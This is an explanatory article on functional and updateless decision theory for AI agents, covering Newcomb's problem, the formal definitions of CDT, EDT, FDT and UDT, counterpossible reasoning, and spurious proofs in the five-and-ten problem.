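# Functional and updateless decision theory for AI agents

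## The two theories and what separates them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two closely related decision theories. Researchers developed them from 2009 onwards with artificial agents in mind, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A program can run in many copies, and anyone who has its source code may be able to predict what it will do. An agent that follows FDT or UDT therefore chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure.

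The two older theories used for comparison are causal decision theory (CDT), which most working decision theorists favour, and evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent following CDT picks the act with the best causal consequences, while one following EDT picks the act that would be the best news. In most everyday choices, all four theories lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when something correlates with the agent's choice without being an effect of it. The usual example involves a good predictor.

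### Two meanings of "if"

All four theories are versions of one rule, which is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as

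$$EU(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

where *a* is an act, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the possible outcomes (*N* of them), *U* gives the utility of each, and *x* is what the agent has observed so far. The term with the hooked arrow is the probability that outcome *o*ⱼ would come about if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The arrow stands for the word "if", and the theories differ over how to read it.

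One reading is conditioning, in which the agent treats "I do *a*" as evidence it has just received and revises all its other beliefs to fit. The other is intervention, in which the agent imagines that something outside it sets its act to *a*, ignores whatever would normally have led to that act, and lets only the act's effects change.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the two readings give different answers. A sensible person is offered two banknotes, one worth $1 and one worth $100, and may keep only one. If we learn that she kept the $1 note, we should suspect that something made it the better choice, perhaps an eccentric nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 notes. If we instead set her choice to the $1 note and leave everything else as it was, she ends up with $99 less than if she had kept the $100 note.

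The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined intervention precisely using causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the procedure as finding the node for the agent's act, cutting the arrows leading into it, setting the node to the value under consideration, and carrying the change forward along the arrows leading out. Nodes that are not downstream of the act keep their old probabilities. This operation is written do(ACT = *a*).

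### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would two-box. She has already left.

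| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses of independence, and in Newcomb's problem the contents of box B are independent of the choice in only two of them. They are logically independent of it because the predictor sometimes errs, so all four cells of the table are possible. They are causally independent of it because nothing the agent does now can move money into or out of the box. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, because learning that the agent took one box would make it very likely that the box was full.

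### Three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT, CDT and FDT in a common notation:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x) = \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a))$$

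The symbols mean the following.

- "argmax" picks out the act *a*, from the finite set 𝒜 of available acts, for which the expression after it is largest.
- *P* is a probability distribution that holds the agent's beliefs, and 𝔼 is the expected value according to *P*.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome.
- OBS and ACT are variables in the agent's model of the world, one for what it observes and one for what it physically does. The lower-case *x* is the particular observation it has made.
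- *G* is a graph of what depends on what. For CDT it contains causal arrows only. For FDT it also contains nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to everything that depends on those outputs.
- The underlined FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a node of this mathematical kind. It stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on the inputs *P*, *G* and *x*. The underlining marks it as a name inside the model, as opposed to the act that the calculation finally produces.

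That last item looks circular because the function refers to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can have a variable for a quantity without yet knowing its value, and that Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent conditions on its act. Given one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The 2017 paper mistakenly prints $999,000.) Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, unless it was already certain that it would take two.

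A CDT agent intervenes on ACT. Box B is not downstream of ACT, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same in both calculations. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about the contents. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

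An FDT agent intervenes further back, on the output of its decision function. Both the act and the prediction depend on that output, because the predictor's model of the agent in effect evaluates the same function. Setting the output to "one box" gives a 0.99 probability that the box is full, and setting it to "two boxes" gives a probability of 0.01. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

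FDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Suppose she predicts one-boxers and two-boxers correctly with the same probability, *q*. One-boxing then has the higher expected payoff in the FDT calculation whenever *q* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or when *q* is above 50.05%.

### Why FDT is not EDT with extra steps

EDT and FDT give the same numbers in Newcomb's problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to distinguish them. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but smokers get cancer more often because a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. With suitable probabilities, the EDT calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence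 that it has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes. The FDT agent also smokes, because changing the output of its decision function would change whether it smokes but not whether it has the lesion.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor differs from the lesion in having a model of the agent's reasoning. If something would differ had a function's output differed, they call its relation to that output *subjunctive dependence*. They illustrate this with two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, though neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, what a scribe copies from the Paris calculator's display also depends on the sum,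 through an ordinary causal chain.

The lesion case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it works only if the agent does not know its own desires. An agent that notices its craving for a cigarette already knows whatever it could have learned about the lesion by smoking, so it can smoke under EDT too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and advise philosophers to abandon the problem. In Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a written conversation between researchers at MIRI and at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski of MIRI goes further and holds that EDT and CDT lead to the same act in this case. The distinction between a predictor and a lesion still holds, but cases that separate FDT from a careful version of EDT are harder to construct than the early literature suggested.

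Defenders of CDT usually reply to Newcomb's problem that the predictor rewards irrational people. Anyone can design a test that pays people for following a silly rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt the rule because of it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for a predicted act regardless of how the agent reasons, so any agent can get the money by predictably taking one box.

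The dominance argument favors taking both boxes because, whatever is in box B, the two together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. This argument assumes CDT's reading of "if", which holds the contents of box B fixed while the act varies. On a reading that instead holds the accuracy of the prediction fixed, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. Dominance therefore cannot settle which reading is right, since each reading has its own version of the argument.

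The CDT and FDT formulas also treat observations differently, which is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem because the agent there observes nothing useful. The CDT formula contains the condition OBS = *x*, so the agent updates, meaning it replaces its earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what it has seen. The FDT formula has no such condition, and the observation appears only in the name of the node. A different observation therefore leads the agent to intervene on a different node but does not change its probabilities. The most disputed question in this area is whether an agent should reason this way once it has observed its situation.

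### Dai's world programs

Eight years before the FDT paper, the computer engineer Wei Dai arrived at much the same theory by thinking about programs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code *S*. The algorithm receives an input *X*, a string of bits that represents all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string *Y*. Dai then asks what the consequences would be if *S* returned *Y* on input *X* instead of some other string *Z*.

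If *S* returns *Y* rather than *Z* on input *X*, any program that calls *S* with that input will run differently from then on. Dai calls these direct effects computational consequences. Logical consequences also include effects on programs that never call *S* but call another subroutine that always returns the same output, since their runs also depend on what *S* returns. Physical consequences then need no separate treatment, because we can regard the universe as one more program with *S* embedded in it.

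The agent does not know which program describes its universe, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, which are now usually called world programs. An execution history *E*ᵢ is a full record of what happens when *P*ᵢ runs. The agent has a utility function *U* over lists of such histories, *E* = ⟨*E*₁, *E*₂, …⟩, and returns the output

$$Y^{*} = \underset{Y}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{E} P_Y(E)\, U(E)$$

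where *P*_Y(*E*) is the probability that the world programs run as recorded in *E*, on the supposition that *S* returns *Y* for the input *X*.

Newcomb's problem makes a very small world program:

```
def world():
    if Predict(S, X) == "one box":
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    if S(X) == "one box":
        return box_B
    return box_B + 1000
```

*S* appears twice, once in the predictor's routine and once when the agent acts. If the agent believes that the routine matches its actual output 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes", as before. The calculation does not refer to causes or to when the prediction was made.

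Dai points out that the procedure also has no Bayesian updating. If a world program never calls *S* with input *X* and does not otherwise depend on the answer, the agent can ignore that program when choosing its output for *X*, but it never sets the program's probability to zero. The agent still acts as if it had learned from its observations where that is useful. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must give the probability of red before each draw, for a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best output is the same as a Bayesian's, the share of red balls left in the urn, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

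Dai's formula and the FDT formula are incomplete in the same place. Dai's formula needs *P*_Y, which he leaves to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings he doesn't specify. FDT needs a graph that shows how everything else would change if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the question of how to find such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Both gaps are hard to fill because a deterministic program has only one possible output on a given input, so to suppose another is to suppose something logically false, a *counterpossible*. The FDT paper approaches the problem by extending Pearl's surgery on graphs from causal arrows to logical ones, whereas Dai's version uses a probability distribution for each supposed output, without a graph or surgery.

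### Outputs and policies

So far the agent has been choosing one output for the input it actually received. It could also choose a *policy*, a complete mapping from possible observations to acts, and then look up what that policy prescribes for the observation at hand. With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies, and with *n* observations and *m* acts there are *m* to the power *n*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a notation in which policy selection takes one line:

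$$f^{*} = \underset{f\in I}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{E} M(f,E)\, U(E), \qquad \text{then output } f^{*}(X)$$

*I* is the set of all policies *f*, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the world programs run as in *E* if the algorithm implements *f*. The algorithm uses the input *X* only after it has found the best policy. Dai made this change in 2010 so that copies of an agent that receive different inputs could coordinate their actions. The earlier version is now called UDT1.0, and the later one UDT1.1.

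Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that selects policies can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, if that is the best policy, but the second agent cannot always imitate the first. They treat policy selection as one of two separate ideas behind UDT. The other is that the agent should vary the logical output of its algorithm instead of the physical act.

Two blackmail cases show that an agent can select policies without accounting for the logical link between its policy and a prediction of it. In the first, a researcher who can predict an agent's behavior from its source code will release a destructive virus only if confident that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. A CDT agent modified to select policies refuses to pay, so the researcher leaves it alone. In the second case, the researcher bases the prediction on the agent's original source code, obtained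 before the agent had any chance to settle on a policy. The same modified agent now pays, because its policy has no causal effect on the prediction. To refuse, it would have to recognize that the prediction still depends logically on its policy.

The published FDT formula ranges over single acts, while UDT1.1 ranges over policies. This difference mostly disappears in the versions that each theory's proponents would endorse. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in footnotes that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, and that they left this out for ease of exposition because they believed it mattered only in dilemmas with several agents.

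### One theory or two

The history explains some of the confusion. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009, before the theory was called "updateless decision theory". Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had been discussing his own theory there and seemed unlikely to publish it soon. Yudkowsky published that theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), as a paper in 2010. A TDT agent also treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation, but it updates on its observations first. FDT followed in October 2017, in a paper addressed to academic philosophers.

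Accounts of how FDT relates to UDT differ, even within MIRI. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein call FDT a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT. Rob Bensinger, who published the 2021 exchange, describes "FDT" as a new name for the family of UDT-like approaches, introduced because "UDT" had come to refer to many different things and seemed unlikely to catch on. He adds that some people have since begun to use "FDT" more narrowly, for only the variants that resemble CDT.

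There is also a case for counting the two theories as distinct. Bensinger quotes Soares as recalling that Dai does not endorse causal-style graphs for counterpossibles and is holding out for some form of conditioning on a distribution that is uncertain about logic. Soares recalls that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* likewise groups UDT with EDT and TDT with CDT.

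Demski uses "FDT" for a broad framework that covers both agents that update and agents that don't, so FDT with updating is roughly TDT. Bensinger does not think the name was meant to be that broad. Some also doubt that it makes sense to compare FDT with the older theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) includes the complaint that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

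Most of this disagreement is about terminology. But Dai and the FDT paper also differ on how to represent logical dependence, and that difference could lead two agents that agree on everything else to act differently.

### Garrabrant's grid

Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, offered a way round the labels in the 2021 exchange. He describes a cube with three axes, each with two positions:

- whether the agent regards itself as a physical object or as an algorithm;
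- whether it evaluates its options in the manner of EDT, by conditionals, or in the manner of CDT, by counterfactuals such as Pearl's interventions;
- whether or not it updates on its observations before it evaluates them.

Demski suggested splitting the algorithm position in two. An agent may think of itself as all its instances and ask which act would be best if they all performed it, or it may think of itself as its policy. This split gives roughly the following classification of the theories.

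| Theory | What the agent varies | Kind of "if" | Updates first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | its own physical act | conditional | yes |
| CDT | its own physical act | counterfactual | yes |
| TDT | one output of its algorithm | counterfactual | yes |
| FDT (2017 formula) | one output of its algorithm | counterfactual | no |
| UDT1.0 | one output of its algorithm | conditional | no |
| UDT1.1 | its whole policy | conditional | no |

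FDT's entry in the table is based on the formula printed in the paper. Bensinger describes the intention behind the paper as "yes algorithm, yes updateless, agnostic about counterfactuals-vs-conditionals", and by that description FDT would also cover the last two rows. Some combinations have no entry in the table, including that of the modified CDT agent from the blackmail cases, which selects policies without updating but thinks of itself as a physical object.

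Garrabrant regards the first axis as the heart of FDT, and Demski reports that nearly everyone in their circle who has thought hard about it favors the algorithmic view. The circle is small, and most academic decision theorists do not share this view. The other two axes remain unsettled even within the circle. Garrabrant suspects that the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals may stop making sense once an agent correctly identifies with its algorithm. Demski has at times thought updatelessness doomed, because a realistic agent may have no single set of prior beliefs from which to judge its policies.

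In any particular case, knowing whether a theory is called "FDT" or "UDT" is less informative than knowing two things about it. The first is whether the agent chooses a physical act, one output of an algorithm, or a whole policy. The second is how the agent represents what depends on that choice, given that the choice may already be fixed and every alternative to it impossible.

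## An agent that already knows what it will do

In the earlier example, an agent may keep only one of two banknotes, one worth $1 and the other $100. There is no predictor and no hidden information, and the agent wants only money. If it is certain before deciding that it will take the $1, then under EDT it does take the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to show what is wrong with conditioning, and they credit the underlying point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977).

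The trouble comes from the definition of conditional probability. For an outcome *o* and an act *a*,

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

If the agent gives "I take the $100" a probability of zero, the top and bottom of this fraction are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The agent therefore has no expected payoff for taking the $100 to compare with the $1. The FDT paper's formal statement of EDT leaves acts of probability zero out of the comparison, so the only option left here is taking the $1.

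The agent's belief is also true. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $1 takes it, and so never sees evidence against the belief. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $100 is just as correct. Such an agent's choice depends on the probabilities it happened to start with, and with suitable ones it could take any action.

Defenders of EDT reply that nobody is completely certain of an act while still deciding on it. That is plausible for people but harder to defend for programs. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a deterministic program in a deterministic environment will take exactly one act, so a sufficiently accurate description of both gives every other act a probability of zero. Such an EDT agent has to be partly ignorant about itself to choose well. This problem comes from what the agent believes, so it arises whether or not the distant past also fixed the act.

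### A small chance of doing otherwise

A little randomness would give the fraction a value. For example, a cosmic ray might strike the agent's hardware and reverse its choice, so taking the $100 would have some tiny probability. But the value can be misleading, and Yudkowsky and Soares devised the Cosmic Ray problem to show this. In it, a ray has a vanishingly small probability of making the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must go to the hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up.

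Suppose the agent is certain that it will decide on the $1. It can then end up with the $100 only if a cosmic ray has hit it. Conditional on taking the $100, the check-up is certain and the payoff is $100 − $1,000 = −$900. Conditional on taking the $1, there was no ray and the payoff is $1. The EDT agent therefore takes the $1. Its expectation about the $100 is correct, because on the rare occasions when it does take the $100, a ray has hit it and it loses $900.

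We can calculate how much self-doubt the agent needs in order to take the $100. Let ε be the chance of a ray and *q* the agent's prior probability of deciding on the $100. When both are small, the probability of a ray given that the agent takes the $100 is about ε/(ε + *q*). The $100 has the higher conditional payoff only if that probability is below 0.099, which requires *q* to be more than about nine times ε. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an agent will take the $100 if it gives itself a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to, but not if it gives itself a one-in-a-million chance. The problem therefore affects only agents that are extremely confident about their own decisions. Making rays more likely doesn't help those agents, because the result depends on how likely a ray is compared with an ordinary decision to take the $100.

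Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the main problem is the information the conditional probabilities contain, rather than the undefined fraction. That information is about what could in fact lead the agent to take an act, which has no bearing on what the act would bring about.

### Setting the output

An FDT agent with the same beliefs takes the $100. It intervenes on its decision function's output, which doesn't involve dividing by the probability of the act, so the calculation still works when that probability is zero.

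The ray interferes between the function's output and the physical act, and so does not depend on the output. The chance of a ray stays at ε whichever output the agent supposes:

- Output "$100": (1 − ε) × $100 + ε × ($1 − $1,000) = $100 − $1,099ε
- Output "$1": (1 − ε) × $1 + ε × ($100 − $1,000) = $1 − $901ε

The $100 is better whenever ε is below one half. A CDT agent, which intervenes on the physical act, also takes the $100. If someone told either agent that, as a matter of statistics, it takes the $100 only when a ray hits it, the agent would take the $100 anyway, making the warning false.

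An FDT agent can also be certain what it will do and still compare that act with the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, it can work out in advance that it will take one box, and so that box B is almost certainly full. It still doesn't take both boxes, because when it imagines doing so, it imagines its function having a different output, and with that output box B would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined situations to notes on scratch paper. The agent uses them to compare its options and doesn't treat them as beliefs about what will happen.

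### The price of the escape

FDT has to evaluate every act except the one the agent will take by reasoning from a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. If the agent's function returns "$100", supposing that it returns "$1" is a contradiction. CDT avoids this because it supposes only that the agent's hand moved differently, which is logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

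Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Given that the function returns "$100", both "if it returned '$1', the agent would get $1" and "if it returned '$1', the agent would get a million dollars" follow. FDT needs a way to accept the first and reject the second. The FDT paper begins with a version of its formula with an operator called *true*, which would take a logical sentence and give the agent's probabilities for a world in which that sentence held. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define this operator, so their main formula takes the graph of dependences as given.

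The graph for the banknotes is trivial, with one arrow from the function's output to the act and another from the act to the payoff. Whoever described the problem supplied these arrows, so the agent did not have to discover them. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether his framework could do the same for logical arrows.

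They argue that this difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. The second argument seems to me the better one, though it shows only that the problem is easier. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker because someone who explores both sides of a conjecture doesn't yet know which is contradictory, whereas the agent with the banknotes may know exactly what it will do.

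Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant called FDT′, in which the agent asks "What if I used a different decision function?" This question avoids supposing anything impossible, because someone could have installed a different program. An FDT′ agent runs a function *d*, which works out how well the agent would do with each of a list of other functions *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on in place of *d*, and then does what the best of them would do.

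This works well enough for the banknotes. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has studied *d*. If the agent imagines running *f*₁ while the predictor still forecasts *d*, the forecast no longer depends on the agent's choice, and the agent will take both boxes as a CDT agent would. To keep the two connected, the agent has to imagine the predictor forecasting as though *d* behaved like *f*₁. But *d* is a fixed function that may behave differently from *f*₁, so the agent is back to reasoning from a counterpossible.

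### Proofs in place of a graph

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses two approaches to the problem, one based on graphs and the other on proof search. The proof-based approach grew out of UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai had called uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and assumed that his "mathematical intuition" subroutine could handle it.

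A year later, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced the subroutine with an explicit procedure. His agent is a program inside a larger program, the world, and it has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

$$\text{agent}() = a \;\Rightarrow\; \text{world}() = u$$

and returns the act for which it has proved the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are easy proofs that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and that two-boxing implies $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

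No one has to draw a graph for this agent. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, considers a predictor that runs a program that looks nothing like the agent's but provably has the same output. If we marked only the agent's own act as under its control, we would miss the prediction, but a search for proofs can find both.

The arrow in the formula is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. So once the agent has taken one box, two-boxing implies $1,000, and it also implies a billion dollars. Nesov explains how such statements can still guide an agent. The agent usually cannot infer which act it will take, but it can make "I take *a*" true by taking *a*. The implication for that act is then a fact about the actual world. The other implications are vacuous, but the agent can't prove which ones those are.

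Slepnev argues that these vacuous statements will not mislead the agent. If it could prove that it won't take two boxes, it could also prove that two-boxing yields any sum whatever, including an enormous one. That second proof would lead it to take two boxes, making the conclusion of the first proof false. This cannot happen if the agent's axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. Slepnev has in mind the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers.

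### The five-and-ten problem

The argument assumes that the agent searches far enough to find the enormous sum. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong if it stops too early. The world is about as simple as a world can be:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Suppose the agent stops searching once it has proved one payoff for each act. We want it to prove that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10, and both statements have easy proofs. But it might first prove a different statement, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls *P*: if the agent takes $5, the world returns 5, and if the agent takes $10, the world returns 0.

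It is surprising that *P* could have a proof at all. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it proves *P*. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof.
2. The agent is looking for proofs of this kind, so it finds this one, and finds it before any proof that taking $10 yields $10.
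3. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. The world returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the agent and the world, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

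The proof is valid and *P* is true, but the agent has $5 less than it could have had. Researchers call such a proof *spurious*. The agent is in much the same position as the EDT agent that was certain of taking $1. In both cases, a poor estimate of an act's value keeps the agent from taking that act, so it never gets feedback that would correct the estimate. Here, acting on the estimate even makes it true in the logician's sense.

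Step 2 is questionable. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) observes that an agent needs substantial information about the order of its own search to infer "I will find it first" from "a proof exists". If the agent could always make this inference, it could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

He then works out what an agent does if it knows its search order and has an oracle that correctly reports whether any given statement is provable. The agent's act depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each act. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, his theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. An agent that starts by trying to prove that the $10 yields nothing and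 the $5 yields $5 will therefore take the $5.

The problem can also come from outside the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. He uses Löb's theorem to write a program that gives the agent a valid proof that taking the $5 is best. So a program may be unfit to serve as Dai's mathematical intuition even if it produces only valid proofs.

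Probabilities don't remove this danger. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. A malicious module assigns 99% probability to "act 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "act 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes act 2, and both statements turn out to be true, so scoring the module on the truth of its statements would never expose it.

### Repairs

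One repair is to have the agent examine every proof up to a generous length. It will then also find the proof that taking the $10 yields $10. Together with *P*, this refutes "I take the $10", so the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields any amount. It would then take the $10, contradicting what it had proved, so *P* cannot have a short proof if the axioms are sound.

The limit on proof length is hard to choose. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls it a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program alone. Preferring shorter proofs doesn't help either. If the world performs a long calculation before it returns 10, the intended proof has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can ignore it and stay about as short as before.

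The 2011 post replaces the length limit with an oracle for provability and a rule, due to Nesov, called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether its axioms prove, for any act, that it will not take that act. If they do, it takes the act immediately. If there is no such act, it looks for a provable payoff for each act and picks the act with the highest payoff.

If the axioms proved that taking $10 yields 0, they would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, because they prove from the world's code that taking it yields 10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, they can't prove a spurious payoff, and the agent takes the $10.

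No actual computer can have such an oracle, so this is more a definition of good choice than a runnable program. Benson-Tilsen also points out that the agent awkwardly seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. But he also proves that, for the agents in his model, the only search order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible payoff first for every act. He regards this as the same strategy in another form.

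Soares and Fallenstein build that order into their proof-based UDT. Their algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the available policies in turn and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome 10. It finds no proof that taking $5 yields 10, because if it did, it would take the $5 and receive 5, which would mean its axioms were unsound. It does find a proof that taking $10 yields 10, so it takes the $10.

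This protection covers only an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never returns "Med", and therefore proves that returning "Med" would yield 3. The algorithm may then recommend "Med". The algorithm also needs a proof of what each policy achieves, and often none exists when the environment involves chance.

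Slepnev found a version that needs no oracle. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), the agent searches until it has proved a payoff for each act, then notes the length *L* of the longest proof. Next, it searches all proofs shorter than 10^*L* for one showing that it will not take some act, and takes that act if it finds one. If the first search found a spurious proof about the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, the second would be long enough to find the intended proof and combine the two to prove that the agent will not take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, so if its axioms are sound, it never finds the spurious proof. The method fails if spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a problem, but he had not found an example.

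People often suggest adding uncertainty here too, as they do for EDT. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent which is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty can give every conditional a value, but that value may be unreasonable, as in the Cosmic Ray problem. Commenters on the 2011 post proposed having the agent occasionally act at random. Slepnev objected that, for this to work, the agent's copies would have to randomize in a correlated way, which is unrealistic in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma.

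A conditional can still mislead even if the agent cannot prove that it will avoid the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, we would naturally say that act 1 would have paid 10.

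But suppose the agent takes act 1. Then there is a proof that act 1 pays 10, and checking that proof is enough to show, within Peano arithmetic, that the agent takes act 1. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the world pays 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So "the agent takes act 1" implies a payoff of 0, and the agent takes act 2.

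This reasoning does not use a proof that the agent avoids act 1. Peano arithmetic has no such proof, because if it proved any statement unprovable, it would in effect prove its own consistency. The chicken rule is therefore not triggered. A provable implication may not describe what would have happened, and this matters again when two agents run similar programs.

### Policies that the agent does not follow

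UDT1.1 chooses a whole policy before it looks at the observation. This changes nothing in the banknote problem. There is nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing a banknote.

In problems with an observation, policy selection removes the conditioning on it, but the agent still has to compare policies. A deterministic agent follows exactly one policy, so to evaluate any other, it has to suppose that its algorithm implements a policy it does not implement. This is as much a contradiction as supposing that the algorithm gives a different output on a single input.

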